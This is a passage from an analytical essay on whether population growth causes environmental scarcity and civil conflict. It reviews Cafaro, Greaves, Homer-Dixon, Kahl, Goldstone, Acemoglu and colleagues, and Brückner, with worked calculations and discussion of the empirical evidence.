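Ecologists reasonably object that prices reflect only what somebody owns and sells. A farmer who pumps from a shared aquifer pays for the pump and the electricity, but not for the water that her neighbours will lack in twenty years, so the water looks cheap until the well runs dry. The atmosphere and the open ocean also earn no rent, because nobody owns them. A small share of income going to resource owners could therefore mean that resources are abundant, or that people are using up the most important ones without paying for them.

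Cafaro's definition of overpopulation tries to capture this unpriced damage. On his account the world is overpopulated if either of the first two conditions below holds, together with both of the others:

1. People are degrading essential ecosystem services in ways that could seriously harm present and future generations.
2. People are displacing wild species so thoroughly that they threaten a mass extinction.
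3. An unprecedentedly large population is part of the cause.
4. A smaller population would make it significantly more likely that people avoid the harm.

He judges that the world meets all four. His evidence for the second includes a 69 per cent average decline in monitored populations of wild vertebrates over about fifty years. For the fourth, he cites Europe, where the rural population has fallen by 20 per cent since 1960 and large animals have returned to abandoned farmland.

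The definition is useful because it is based on what people are likely to do, rather than on what an ideal diet or an unbuilt technology would allow. It is also easy to satisfy, because population only has to be "part" of the cause and the fourth condition sets no date by which having fewer people must help. The extinction of wild species, however bad, is not the kind of scarcity the pathway depends on. A world could be overpopulated in Cafaro's sense because it had lost most of its large animals, even if its people were well fed and at peace.

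His broadest evidence comes from the planetary boundaries, nine limits within which, their authors think, humanity can go on using the Earth safely. Cafaro relied on a 2023 assessment in which humanity had crossed six of them. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) now counts seven in PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026). All seven are getting worse, as Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reports:

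| Zone | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change, biosphere integrity, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, synthetic substances |
| Increasing risk | Land use, fresh water, ocean acidification |
| Safe | Airborne particles, the ozone layer |

Fertiliser is the main source of the nitrogen and phosphorus, and farming uses most of the land and water. So the farming methods that kept Ehrlich's forecast from coming true account for much of three of these breaches. The best reason to think Ehrlich was not simply wrong is that the green revolution relieved a food shortage partly by depleting natural resources that had no price.

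The boundaries describe departures from the stable conditions of the past 11,700 years. Crossing one marks rising risk, but it does not mean that a resource is about to run out or predict when harvests or water supplies would fail. The boundaries also do not track population closely. The ozone layer was thinning when governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible. It kept thinning into the 1990s but has been recovering slowly since about 2000, while the population has grown from about 6 billion to more than 8 billion. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an online companion to the assessment, treats this as proof that people can defend a limit when they act together, though Sangomla notes that the recovery has slowed. Kuruc goes further and argues that shared resources need rules rather than fewer users, since tiny bands of early hunters probably drove many large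 mammals to extinction. He concedes that a small population may find it easier to vote for a catch limit on a fishery, because the limit leaves more fish for each person.

### Climate change and the problem of timing

The philosopher Greaves argues that slower population growth does not necessarily reduce warming, even though fewer people emit less carbon in any given year. Peak warming depends almost entirely on the total carbon dioxide that humanity ever emits, and hardly at all on how quickly it does so. Eight billion people emitting 5 tonnes each a year for 50 years would emit 2,000 billion tonnes, the same total as four billion people emitting at that rate for 100 years. Having fewer people alive at once therefore lowers peak warming only if humanity does not take correspondingly longer to stop emitting.

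Greaves calls the second case "population spreading", because the same people live the same lives over a longer stretch of time. She does not think reality is quite like that, and gives two reasons why a smaller population would probably still help. First, existing solar panels and wind turbines produce a certain amount of energy each year however many people there are, so a smaller population could meet more of its needs from them. Second, slower warming leaves more time to adapt. Rodents can shift their range by about 12 kilometres a decade, while the climate they are used to may move by 10 to 20. A plant breeder needs a full growing season for each trial of a new crop, whatever the population. However, fewer people would also mean fewer researchers working on clean energy, and she cannot determine the direction of that effect. She admits that her conclusion that smaller numbers would reduce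 emissions is a guess.

Dean Spears and Michael Geruso reach a more definite result by a different route. With three co-authors they argue that population changes too slowly to matter much. Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, begin with a simple formula. If population grows at a rate *n* and emissions per person fall at a rate *d*, then

all future emissions = this year's emissions ÷ (*d* − *n*)

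Suppose emissions per person fall by 1.8 per cent a year and population shrinks by 0.2 per cent a year. Total emissions then fall by about 2 per cent a year, so humanity will emit another 50 years' worth of carbon at today's rate, about as much as it has already emitted. If population instead held steady, which would require about 12 per cent more births, total emissions would fall by 1.8 per cent a year and future emissions would rise to about 55 years' worth. That is roughly a tenth more future carbon, but only a twentieth more when past emissions are included. The effect is small because the steady population would take fifty years to become 10 per cent larger than the shrinking one, and by then each person would emit much less.

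The team then ran a full climate and economic model. In one scenario, the population follows the UN's medium projection and keeps shrinking after 2100. In the other, fertility in every country below replacement rises to replacement immediately and stays there. The second scenario has 17 per cent more people by 2100 and billions more by 2200, but it is less than 0.1°C warmer, even though the model assumes slow progress on emissions and warming that eventually passes 4°C.

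Cafaro cites a much larger effect from O'Neill and colleagues (2012), who found that following the UN's low population path would provide 40 per cent of the emission cuts needed to keep warming below 2°C this century. Budolfson and colleagues don't address that estimate directly, but they discuss a similar one, in which lower fertility reduces annual emissions by 35 per cent by 2100. They accept that it may be correct but call it misleading, because warming depends on total emissions over time, and a 35 per cent cut in 2100 would save little carbon if most energy is clean by then.

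Their result depends on emissions per person continuing to fall. If those emissions barely fall and the world warms by more than 6°C, the larger population adds up to a third of a degree. Kuruc, one of the five authors, thinks this extra warming would be inconsequential in a world already so hot. That seems too dismissive, since in the model's own damage function each further degree does more damage than the last. But if people learn to remove carbon from the air cheaply, a larger population might end up with a cooler planet, because more people could share the cost of cleaning up old emissions.

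Both sides have sponsors with a stake in the answer. Population Matters, a charity that campaigns for smaller populations, supports the journal that published Cafaro. The Musk Foundation, whose founder often warns about falling birth rates, helped fund Budolfson and colleagues. But the timing argument is simple enough to check by hand, and it holds up. It also answers part of Greaves's concern about the speed of warming, because two paths that differ by less than 0.1°C after almost two centuries cannot differ much in speed. Climate change may do great damage to harvests and water supplies this century, but the number of children people have from now on will make little difference to that damage.

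## How scarcity could lead to violence

Most people who run short of land or water never resort to violence. In *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict*, Homer-Dixon (1994) argued that shortages were already contributing to wars in poor countries, but he accepted that poverty and social conflict are not clearly correlated. Anyone who links scarcity to violence therefore has to explain why shortages lead to organised killing in a few places but to hunger, migration or better farming elsewhere.

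### Three sources of scarcity

Homer-Dixon compares a resource to a pie. Scarcity is supply-induced when the pie shrinks, as when farmers erode the soil or drain an aquifer. It is demand-induced when more people share the pie, so the slices get thinner, and structural when some people take much bigger slices than others. *Environmental Scarcity and Violent Conflict*, Percival and Homer-Dixon's (1998) study of South Africa, uses these three terms. The theory covers renewable resources such as cropland, fresh water, forests and fisheries, but not oil or metals.

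In *States, Scarcity, and Civil Strife in the Developing World* (2006), the political scientist Colin Kahl gives a simple example of how the three combine. He imagines two 40-hectare areas with ten farmers each, where a family needs at least 1 hectare to live. In one area, every farmer has 4 hectares. In the other, two farmers hold 24 hectares in total and the other eight have 2 each. Nobody is short of land yet. If the population then grows by 3 per cent a year, it doubles roughly every 23 years. The table adds a case in which erosion also removes land, at an invented rate of 1 per cent a year.

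| | Years until equal farmers fall below 1 hectare | Years until the poor farmers in the unequal area do |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth only | 47 | 23 |
| Population growth and erosion | 35 | 18 |

Inequality hastens the shortage more than erosion does, but with no population growth and no erosion, neither area would ever run short. The example leaves out adaptation, such as the shorter fallows that Boserup described.

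A definition this broad makes it hard to say how much of a conflict is due to population. In South Africa the white minority owned about 86 per cent of the land. The population of the homelands, the territories to which apartheid confined black South Africans, grew from 4.5 million to 11 million between 1960 and 1980, partly because police forcibly moved people there. Percival and Homer-Dixon count the crowding as demand-induced scarcity, though government policy caused much of it. Political ecologists go further and treat most scarcity as a product of unequal power. Schwartz, Deligiannis and Homer-Dixon (2000), in *The Environment and Violent Conflict*, reply that unequal shares matter only because the resource is finite and people want it. That is a fair defence of studying the three kinds of scarcity together, but population growth may still have contributed very little to a war that follows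 "environmental scarcity" in this sense.

### From shortage to violence

Homer-Dixon describes two common routes. In resource capture, powerful people see a shortage coming and change the rules to get more of what is left. In ecological marginalisation, unequal ownership and population growth push poor people onto fragile land, which they then degrade.

His main example of capture comes from the Senegal River, which separates Senegal from Mauritania. Both populations were growing by nearly 3 per cent a year, and in the 1970s a serious drought and the prospect of chronic food shortages led the region's governments to seek foreign money for two dams. Land along the river rose sharply in value because the dams would make intensive, irrigated farming possible. Mauritania's elite, mainly white Moors, rewrote the land law and in effect ended the right of black Africans to farm, herd and fish on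 the Mauritanian bank.

In the spring of 1989 Mauritanians killed Senegalese farmers in the valley, and ethnic violence broke out in both countries. Several hundred people died. Mauritania's government then declared the black Mauritanians living along the river to be Senegalese, seized their property and expelled about 70,000 people.

The case is good evidence that an elite will grab land when its value jumps, but weaker evidence about scarcity. The land became worth seizing because the dams were about to make it more productive, and Homer-Dixon himself notes a long history of racism by white Moors. Population growth comes in only at the start, as one reason governments feared food shortages and wanted dams.

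The Philippines is his example of marginalisation. A small elite owned most of the good lowland, the population was growing by 2.5 to 3 per cent a year, and neither farms nor factories could employ everyone. Millions of people moved to steep hillsides, where they cleared forest and the soil washed away. During the 1970s and 1980s, communist guerrillas found willing recruits there, where the central government had little control.

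Population growth plays its clearest role in a third case, the migration from Bangladesh to north-east India. Bangladesh had only about 0.08 hectares of cropland per person. Homer-Dixon attributes the growing shortage mostly to population growth, because floods kept the soil fertile and land ownership, though very unequal, had changed little in decades. He estimates that migration added 12 to 17 million people to neighbouring parts of India. Members of the Lalung people in Assam accused Bengali migrants of stealing the best farmland, and during a bitter election in 1983 they killed nearly 1,700 Bengalis in five hours in the village of Nellie. Politics contributed here too, because Indian politicians had encouraged the migration to win votes. Homer-Dixon adds that Canada, Thailand and Malawi have absorbed many migrants without conflict.

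He expected this kind of violence to stay mostly within countries, and found little evidence that shortages of renewable resources lead states to fight each other.

### Weak governments and opportunistic ones

Jack Goldstone, a sociologist who studies revolutions, thinks writers on scarcity misunderstand how political crises begin. In *Population and Security* (2002), he argues that misery alone does not produce large-scale violence. Somebody has to organise the miserable, and the government has to be too divided or too short of money to stop them. A solvent government with the support of its elites can survive much popular anger.

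Scarcity might weaken a government by raising its costs while cutting its income. Farmers who lose their land move to the cities, where they need food, housing and work. The government spends more on subsidies and public jobs just as falling harvests reduce its tax revenue. It can then borrow, print money, tax people who are already angry, or rely on corruption to keep its allies loyal. Rising land prices benefit some members of the elite and hurt others, who then have a reason to look for followers.

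Goldstone sees little role for soil erosion or deforestation in causing violence, but he takes peasants' need for land more seriously. When a growing peasant population competes with large estates for land, he considers conflict "nearly inevitable" unless cities supply enough jobs. He finds such conflicts in the French, Mexican, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Because he lists only places where revolutions happened, we can't learn from his examples how many crowded peasant populations stayed peaceful.

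In a later essay, Goldstone writes that population growth causes conflict mainly when populations become too young, or grow or urbanise too fast, for the economy and the government to absorb, rather than through resource shortages. If he is right, population growth could lead to civil conflict even where land and water are plentiful. That would still be a reason to worry about rapid growth, but it would bypass the pathway's second link.

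Kahl accepts the account of failing states but adds that a weak government gives people a motive for violence as well as an opportunity. When the government can no longer protect people, each group has a reason to arm itself, and its neighbours may take this as preparation for an attack. He also argues that leaders who fear losing power can start violence themselves by using land shortages and local grievances to set groups against each other. He calls this state exploitation. *Population Growth, Environmental Degradation, and State-Sponsored Violence* (Kahl, 1998) applies this argument to Kenya, where ethnic violence broke out between 1991 and 1993. Groups allied with President Daniel arap Moi fought groups associated with his opponents, and Kahl traces the clashes directly to the regime's determination to survive.

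A theory in which scarcity can produce violence through either weak governments or scheming ones could be made to fit almost any conflict. Kahl limits it with two conditions, which the Wilson Center's *Civil Strife in the Developing World* summarises from his 2006 talk. Violence is more likely where society divides easily along ethnic, religious or class lines (high "groupness") and where few groups have any influence over the government. A divided, exclusive country should therefore be at much more risk than an inclusive one with the same shortage of land.

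### A model of fighting over land

Three economists have put the central idea into equations. Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson (2019), in *Population and Conflict*, use the model to motivate their estimates of how population growth affected civil war after 1940. It treats the population as the workforce and begins with total output:

Y = F(Z, N, A) = f(N)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Total output |
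| Z | Land, which is fixed in amount |
| N | The number of people, each supplying one unit of labour |
| A | Technology |
| F | The rule that turns land, labour and technology into output |
| f(N) | Output for a given number of people, with land and technology held constant |
| f′(N) | The extra output from one more worker, which is also the wage |
| R | Total land rent, equal to f(N) − N × f′(N), or whatever is left after paying wages |
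| θ | The fraction of all land that one person owns |

Doubling both land and labour would double output. Doubling labour alone does not, because each new worker has less land to work with. Each person's income is the wage plus a share of the rent:

income = f′(N) + θ × R

As the population N rises, wages fall and total land rent rises. Suppose output is the square root of the product of land and labour, with 100 units of land. With 100 people, output is 100, the wage is 0.5 and total rent is 50. With 400 people, output is 200, the wage is 0.25 and total rent is 100. Somebody who owned a hundredth of the land in both cases would see their wage halve and their rental income double, so land would matter much more to them.

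Now divide society into two equal-sized groups, *j* and *k*. If they fight, everyone loses a fraction ρ of their wages. Group *j* wins with probability p_j and takes a fraction λ_k of the other group's land. It loses with probability p_k, which is 1 − p_j, and then gives up a fraction λ_j of its own. The expected gain to a member of group *j*, written π_j, is

π_j = −ρ × f′(N) + (p_j × λ_k × θ_k − p_k × λ_j × θ_j) × R

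where θ_j and θ_k are the fractions of land that a member of each group owns. The term before the plus sign is the lost wages. The part in brackets is the land that group *j* expects to win minus the land it expects to lose. Fighting pays when π_j is above zero, so the bracket has to be positive and the rent at stake has to exceed the lost wages. For a group on the verge of fighting, population growth tips the balance in two ways, because lower wages make fighting cheaper and higher rents make the land more valuable.

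The fraction λ is small when assets are hard to seize or worth little to anyone else. A winner can take over a field, but a skilled worker can leave, and a factory may be useless once its suppliers have fled. So Acemoglu and colleagues expect more conflict over land and minerals in farming economies than in industrial ones.

The model has no deaths in it, which makes war look cheaper than it is.

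### A calculation: when does fighting pay?

The published equation holds each person's fraction of the land fixed as the population grows, but four hundred people cannot each own a hundredth of it. The calculation here instead sets each person's fraction, θ, to 1/N, where N is the population.

In the square-root example, a person owns one four-hundredth of the land after the population quadruples. Their wage and the rent from that land have both fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. The land they could win by fighting has lost exactly as much value as the wages they would give up, so they have no more reason to fight than before.

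Let *s* be land's share of all income, or R/Y. If the two groups own equal amounts of land and both stand to lose the same fraction λ, fighting pays for a group with probability *p* of winning when

s > ρ ÷ [ρ + (2p − 1) × λ]

Take a 60 per cent chance of winning, half the loser's land seized and 5 per cent of wages lost. The threshold is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5), or one third. It is sensitive to all three numbers:

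| Assumption changed | Land's share of income above which fighting pays |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 70% chance of winning | 20% |
| 55% chance of winning | 50% |
| A quarter of the loser's land seized | 50% |
| 20% of wages lost | 67% |

In an earlier version of the model, from *Population and Civil War* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson, 2017), conflict destroys a fraction of all output instead of wages alone. With θ again set to 1/N and the original numbers, the threshold in this version is about 53 per cent.

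Natural resources earn about 5 per cent of world income, on Kuruc's figures. With that share and the original odds and spoils, people would gain from fighting only if they lost less than about 0.5 per cent of their wages. In a farming country where land earns 30 per cent of income, they could lose up to 4.3 per cent of their wages before fighting stopped being worthwhile. Few civil wars cause such small losses, although the people who start one may expect it to.

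Population growth matters here only if it raises *s*, which depends on how easily labour can replace land. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1, as in the square-root example, land's share of income stays the same as population grows. Above 1, the share falls, and below 1, when labour is a poor substitute for land, it rises. If the elasticity is 0.5 and land starts with 25 per cent of income, population growth of 50 per cent raises land's share to the one-third threshold, and a doubling raises it to 40 per cent.

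Boserup's villagers substituted labour for land by weeding, manuring and irrigating to get larger harvests. The model's prediction is strongest where farmers have already done all this and have no other work available.

Technology can cancel out the effect of population growth if it works like adding land. If the population doubles while better seeds make each hectare as useful as two, everyone has as much effective land as before, and wages, rent per person and land's share of income do not change. An improvement that raises wages and rents by the same percentage does not cancel the effect. It raises what a group would give up by fighting and what it would gain in equal proportion, so a group on the verge of fighting remains on the verge. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect population growth to cause trouble only when it outpaces technology.

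### Why the groups do not strike a bargain

Fighting destroys wages, so both groups would be better off if the likely loser paid the likely winner not to fight. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this deal may fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side cannot be trusted to keep a promise that both want it to keep.

Suppose a group can fight only in some years, perhaps when the army is divided or an election has gone wrong. Let *q* be the probability that it can fight in any given year, and β the value today of one unit of income a year from now. If victory would bring an expected gain of 1 unit a year forever, that gain is worth 1 ÷ (1 − β) today, or 20 if β is 0.95.

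If the first group always has this chance, the other group can buy peace for 1 a year, and its promise to keep paying is believable because stopping would lead to an attack. If the chance comes only one year in ten, the other group has no reason to pay in the nine quiet years, so the first group won't believe a promise to pay every year. The payments in dangerous years would then have to be about 7 each to be worth 20 in total. If the other group can't afford that much, the first group fights while it can.

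The model allows only cash payments. Handing over land would avoid much of the problem, since the recipients would not have to rely on promises of future payments. Events in Tripura, another Indian state that received many Bengali migrants, fit this reasoning quite well. A violent insurgency began there in 1980. According to Homer-Dixon, it eased only after the government promised to return the land Tripuris had lost and to halt further migration. But the migration continued, and he judged the agreement to be in jeopardy.

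### Abundance instead of scarcity

Some economists think that abundant resources, rather than scarce ones, lead to violence. In what Kahl calls the honey pot hypothesis, rebels fight because they can capture a valuable resource, such as diamonds or oil, and use the proceeds to pay for weapons and recruits. Paul Collier, the best-known advocate of this view, held that rebellions either aim to plunder natural resources or depend on doing so.

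A related argument is that resource wealth weakens governments. An oil boom draws workers and money away from manufacturing, which leaves the country exposed when oil prices fall. Rulers who rely on oil revenue also have less need to tax their citizens, so they have less reason to bargain with them.

Kahl replies that this applies mainly to minerals. Diamonds are valuable for their weight, come from a few places and are easy to sell, whereas rebels cannot carry away and sell a watershed. He also points out that a resource can be abundant locally but scarce globally, which makes it worth stealing. Collier's measure of abundance, raw-material exports as a share of national income, is high in oil states but also in poor farming countries that may be short of good land. Indra de Soysa, who also favours greed as an explanation, conceded that such results could equally indicate a Malthusian crisis.

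The model of Acemoglu and colleagues cannot separate the two accounts either. If prospectors find oil, R rises and wages need not change, so fighting becomes more attractive without any population growth. A war over a valuable resource is therefore poor evidence for the pathway unless population growth made the resource valuable. Population growth may well raise the value of farmland in a crowded district, but it seldom explains the value of minerals, because their prices have followed population only loosely.

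### Cases chosen for their violence

Homer-Dixon's group studied places that appeared to have both scarcity and violence. Nils Petter Gleditsch of the Peace Research Institute Oslo objected to this method in a widely read critique, *Armed Conflict and the Environment* (1998). For example, if 50 countries had severe scarcity and 50 did not, and five in each group had a civil war, scarcity would make no difference to the number of wars. But a researcher who studied only the five wars in the scarce countries would find scarcity every time, and would probably find people who said they fought over land.

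The group chose its cases this way deliberately, and Percival and Homer-Dixon defend "biased case selection" as useful in the early stages of research. Schwartz and colleagues explain the reasoning more fully by distinguishing a causal mechanism (how one thing leads to another) from a causal effect (how much difference the cause makes). Doctors knew that smokers got more cancer long before anyone understood how tobacco causes it, and both findings were useful. Tracing events in a single country can uncover a mechanism, and they say the group never claimed to have measured how powerful scarcity is compared with other causes.

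This answers Gleditsch on the narrow point. Resource capture is a real process, and researchers might never have found it from statistics alone. But Homer-Dixon also predicted an upsurge of violence in the coming decades, which requires some idea of how large the effect is. We need the same estimate to set *b* in the pathway's formula, and even good case studies of violent places cannot provide it.

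Hauge and Ellingsen's *Beyond Environmental Scarcity* (1998) was one of the first attempts to properly compare countries with and without conflict. Goldstone reports that, in their results for 1980 to 1992, deforestation, land degradation and shortage of fresh water raised the probability of civil war by 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, and that of smaller armed conflicts by 4 to 8 per cent. Poverty, the type of government and past instability mattered far more. Goldstone admits that the environmental data were poor, which could hide a larger effect.

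### Settling claims without fighting

Goldstone explains these weak results by arguing that people usually settle such disputes by negotiation. Fighting over a shrinking resource does not produce more of it, and nearly always costs more than the alternatives. A district short of water can replace open ditches with drip irrigation, grow less thirsty crops or buy food from elsewhere. Trade may matter a good deal. Urdal reports that de Soysa found more armed conflict in densely populated countries after controlling for how much they traded, perhaps because a country that imports little depends more on its own land.

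The argument works well when the people who decide on war also suffer the losses. In Kahl's account of Kenya, the president's circle stood to keep power, while ordinary farmers bore the losses. A conflict can therefore make sense to the few people able to start it even when it is wasteful for the country.

Ordinary people also have good reasons to stay out of a fight. Someone who joins a rebellion risks death and loses wages, but makes almost no difference to who wins, and might have shared in any land reform without fighting. Acemoglu and colleagues leave this problem out of their model by treating each group as a single decision-maker. Kahl tries to address it with his concept of "groupness", since people who already share a church, a clan or a militia can more easily reward those who fight and punish those who stay at home.

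Governments can change these calculations without making more land available. The upland insurgency in the Philippines waned somewhat after Ferdinand Marcos fell from power in 1986, though Homer-Dixon notes that economic conditions in the countryside had hardly improved. He attributes the decline to an elected government that people considered more legitimate, and to guerrilla leaders who were too rigid to adapt to it.

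## Whether population growth has caused civil wars

The insurgency in the Philippines followed rapid population growth, but also widespread landlessness, poverty and years of dictatorship, and nobody can tell from one country how much each contributed. Comparing many countries should help, but simple comparisons mislead. War slows population growth, because people die, flee or put off having children, and this can hide an effect of growth on war. Poverty can exaggerate the effect, because it tends to go with both high birth rates and rebellion. Fast-growing countries could therefore have more wars even if growth did not cause them.

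### Large countries and small ones

Differences in country size also make it harder to tell whether population pressure causes civil war. *Population Size and Civil Conflict Risk*, a working paper by the economist Markus Brückner, reports that Sudan averaged about 28 million people between 1981 and 2004 and had an armed conflict in 92 per cent of those years, while Sierra Leone had about 4 million people and a conflict in 41 per cent of them. These figures do not show that population pressure made Sudan more violent, because a large country has more places where a rebellion can start.

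Suppose that ten regions, each with 3 million people, independently have a 2 per cent chance of a rebellion in any year. A country made up of one region would have a conflict in 2 per cent of years, while a country made up of all ten would have one in 18 per cent of years, although its people would be in no more danger.

The usual definitions make this worse, because a threshold such as 25 battle deaths a year is a much smaller share of a large population than of a small one. Raising the threshold to 1,000 deaths reduces Sierra Leone's share of years in conflict from 41 to 8 per cent, but Sudan's only from 92 to 83. *Population Size, Concentration, and Civil War* (Raleigh and Hegre, 2009) surveys three sets of explanations for this familiar pattern.

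One remedy is to compare each country with its own past. Brückner (2011) did this in *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War*, using worldwide data for 1945 to 1999. When he compared countries with one another, a country with twice the population of another was about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a civil war in any given year. When he compared each country only with itself and removed shocks common to all countries, a doubling of population raised the probability by just 0.6 points, though the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 9. He also held income per head constant, so the estimate leaves out any effect that population growth has by making people poorer. Still, the large number of civil wars in populous countries is very poor evidence that population growth causes them.

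### Medical advances as a test

War can change a country's population, so comparing a country with its own past cannot by itself show whether population growth caused war. Economists often deal with this problem by finding an instrumental variable, something that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Acemoglu and colleagues used the medical advances of the 1940s. Penicillin and other antibiotics, the insecticide DDT and international health campaigns cut deaths from infectious disease around the world, and the countries that had suffered most from those diseases gained the most people. A few industrialised countries made most of the discoveries, so their timing had little to do with the chances of civil war in countries such as Ecuador or Indonesia.

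The three economists calculated a "predicted mortality" for each country by adding up its 1940 death rates from 13 diseases and setting each rate to zero once a remedy became available worldwide. Suppose a country lost 200 people per 100,000 to malaria that year and 150 to tuberculosis. Its predicted mortality would start at 350, fall to 150 when DDT became available and fall to zero when tuberculosis drugs did. The measure does not depend on how well the country's government ran its clinics after 1940, which might also affect the risk of rebellion.

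Between 1940 and 1980, the predicted annual death rate fell by an average of 469 per 100,000 people. This raised population by about 45 per cent, roughly half of the growth that took place. Growth of this kind led to an estimated 4.2 more years of civil war in the 1980s than in the 1940s, with a margin of error from about 1.3 to 7 years. That estimate is for a rise of 0.68 in the natural logarithm of population, which was the sample average and is almost a doubling. A civil war here means one with at least 1,000 battle deaths in total.

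A simpler comparison gives a smaller estimate. In countries where predicted mortality fell by more than the median, the average time at war rose from 0.98 years in the 1940s to 2.09 in the 1980s. In the other countries, it fell from 0.44 years to 0.25. Time at war therefore rose by 1.3 years in the first group relative to the second, while the first group's population grew about 40 per cent more. This is 0.38 years for each extra 10 per cent of population, compared with 0.62 in the main estimate, which also uses the size of each country's fall in mortality.

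The figure of 4.2 years can't be a literal average either. Countries in the sample spent, on average, 0.7 years of the 1940s at war and 1.2 years of the 1980s. If population growth had added 4.2 years, they would have spent minus 3 years of the 1980s at war without it. The estimate comes from comparing faster-growing countries with slower-growing ones, and applying it to all growth since 1940 assumes that the relationship stays linear well beyond the range of the data. The estimate is good evidence that growth raised the risk of war, but much weaker evidence of the size of the increase.

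### How well the result holds up

The method would give a false result if high-disease countries had already been growing more populous or more violent before the medicines arrived. Acemoglu and colleagues found no significant trend of either kind from 1900 to 1940, though they could check for a trend in conflict in only 36 countries.

The table gives some of their other estimates, all of which use the change in disease except the plain correlation.

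| Test | Extra years of conflict per decade for 10% more people |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.62 |
| Plain correlation between population and conflict | 0.32 |
| Low- and middle-income countries only | 0.83 |
| Conflict in the 1950s used in place of the 1940s | 0.42 |
| Change from the 1940s to the 2000s | 0.30 |
| Densely populated countries | 0.93 |
| Sparsely populated countries | 0.33 (not significant) |
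| Conflicts related to natural resources | 0.92 |
| Conflicts unrelated to natural resources | 0.09 (not significant) |

Every estimate is positive, but the sizes vary widely. The estimate that extends to the 2000s is about half the main one, partly because the Cold War had ended. Population growth had a larger effect in countries where the CIA and the KGB had intervened more often. Outside money and weapons may have turned disputes over land into wars. If so, the 1980s are a poor guide to decades with less outside intervention. But great-power rivalry has since returned, so the larger estimate could become relevant again.

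The country-size problem partly remains, because a population that doubles could push a rebellion over the 1,000-death threshold even if each person's risk of dying stayed the same. To check this, the economists also measured battle deaths relative to population and still found an effect. However, they divided by each country's population in 1940, so their measure would rise somewhat even if deaths only kept pace with population.

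Decolonisation is another possible explanation. India, Pakistan and Indonesia all had large falls in predicted mortality and became independent in the 1940s, and groups in new states often fight over who will govern. But the results are very similar without any Asian countries, which makes this explanation less likely.

Better health could also affect conflict without changing the number of people, such as by giving both sides fitter soldiers. Acemoglu and colleagues found little sign that adult health, age structure or education explained their results, but they advise caution because they cannot rule out every such route. Their other main caution is that the sample leaves out nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa, where most future population growth will occur, because most countries there have no reliable records of causes of death from the 1940s.

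They found no effect of population growth on wars between states.

### Resources and slow economies

The extra conflicts were mainly about natural resources, and countries where income per head grew more slowly than the median account for about 97 per cent of the estimated effect. The economists' model of fighting over land predicts both patterns.

That second result is weaker than it looks. Civil war damages an economy, so a country that spent the 1980s at war would probably have been grouped with the slow-growing economies whatever started the fighting. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also divided countries by the world prices of their exports, which a local war seldom changes. Countries with more years of bad export prices account for about three-quarters of the effect, and the others for a quarter. Hardship still seems to matter, but population growth may be harmful even in countries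 that avoid it.

### Malaria in Mexico

The economists repeated their test within Mexico, which removes differences between national governments. In 1940, malaria caused 24 per cent of all deaths in the state of Tabasco but no more than 1 per cent in ten other states. DDT spraying reached the whole country by 1948, and malaria had almost disappeared as a cause of death by 1970. Municipalities with an average climate for malaria gained about 12 per cent more people between 1940 and 1960 than those too cool for the disease.

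The researchers measured conflict by searching every article that two national newspapers published in the 1960s for reports of violent protest. A 10 per cent larger population led to 1.3 more violent protests per 100,000 people, where the average was 2.3. If protests had only kept pace with population, the increase would have been about 0.2. About two-thirds of the extra protests concerned water, land, mining or farm products. The effect was larger where drought had struck during the growing season, but not where it had struck at harvest time, when drought does crops little harm.

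Getting rid of malaria might also have made lowland farms more valuable and drawn in settlers, as the dams did on the Senegal River. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the lives saved, and the births that followed, would have raised population by about 9 per cent. That makes natural growth the larger part of the increase, though migration may explain some of the remaining 3 percentage points. The test supports the idea that population growth leads to disputes over resources, but it doesn't show that those disputes become wars, because Mexico had no civil war in either the 1940s or the 1980s.

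### Drought in sub-Saharan Africa

Acemoglu and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had tried to isolate the causal effect of population on conflict, and it covered sub-Saharan Africa, which their own work could not. In *Population Size and Civil Conflict Risk* (2010), Brückner examined 37 countries in the region from 1981 to 2004. He found that a 5 per cent increase in population raised the risk of civil conflict by around six percentage points.

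Brückner's instrumental variable was severe drought, defined as the largest 5 per cent of falls in rainfall over two consecutive years. In the working paper, such a drought reduced a country's population by about 1.6 per cent, because people died, left or had fewer children. The number of refugees from the affected countries rose by more than 80 per cent. Severe droughts also led to less conflict, which he attributes to the smaller population.

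His conclusion holds only if drought affects conflict solely through population size, but drought also ruins harvests. He therefore controls for income per head, using ordinary changes in rainfall and the world prices of each country's exports to separate the effect of income on war from the effect of war on income. Drought could still affect conflict in other ways. Rebels who live off villages cannot fight for long when the villages have no food, and families searching for food may have no sons to spare for an army. Either would reduce conflict during a famine even if the population stayed the same.

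Brückner tested for a direct effect of drought on conflict and found none. But the test assumes that ordinary rainfall and export prices affect conflict only through income and population. His instruments also predict population and income rather weakly when used together, by a standard statistical test, though an estimation method designed for weak instruments gave similar results.

The estimated effect depends heavily on what else the calculation includes. The simplest version in the working paper implies that each 1 per cent of population growth adds 1.2 percentage points to the risk of conflict, which matches the published figure. When Brückner allowed each country its own trend and removed shocks common to all of them, the effect grew to 6.6 points. Sub-Saharan Africa's population grew by about 2.5 per cent a year, or roughly 76 per cent over the period he studied. The lower estimate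 implies that this growth raised the risk of conflict by nearly 70 points, and the higher one implies more than 370 points, which is impossible for a probability. These estimates might describe the effect of a sudden loss of population, but they can't describe the effect of decades of births.

Brückner's estimated effect also fell to about a third of its size, and was no longer distinguishable from zero, when he counted only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He attributes the drop to the threshold excluding small countries such as Sierra Leone.

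Even if Brückner's numbers are right, they may have little to do with scarcity. In the Malthusian mechanism, population growth leads to trouble by lowering income per head, but Brückner holds income per head constant. He found the strongest effects in ethnically divided countries and almost none in federal ones. He argues that a larger population is more likely to contain groups that want to govern themselves, and that some of these groups try to secede. That would be a reason to expect more civil wars as African populations grow, but it would bypass the pathway's second link, as Goldstone's account of overstretched governments does.

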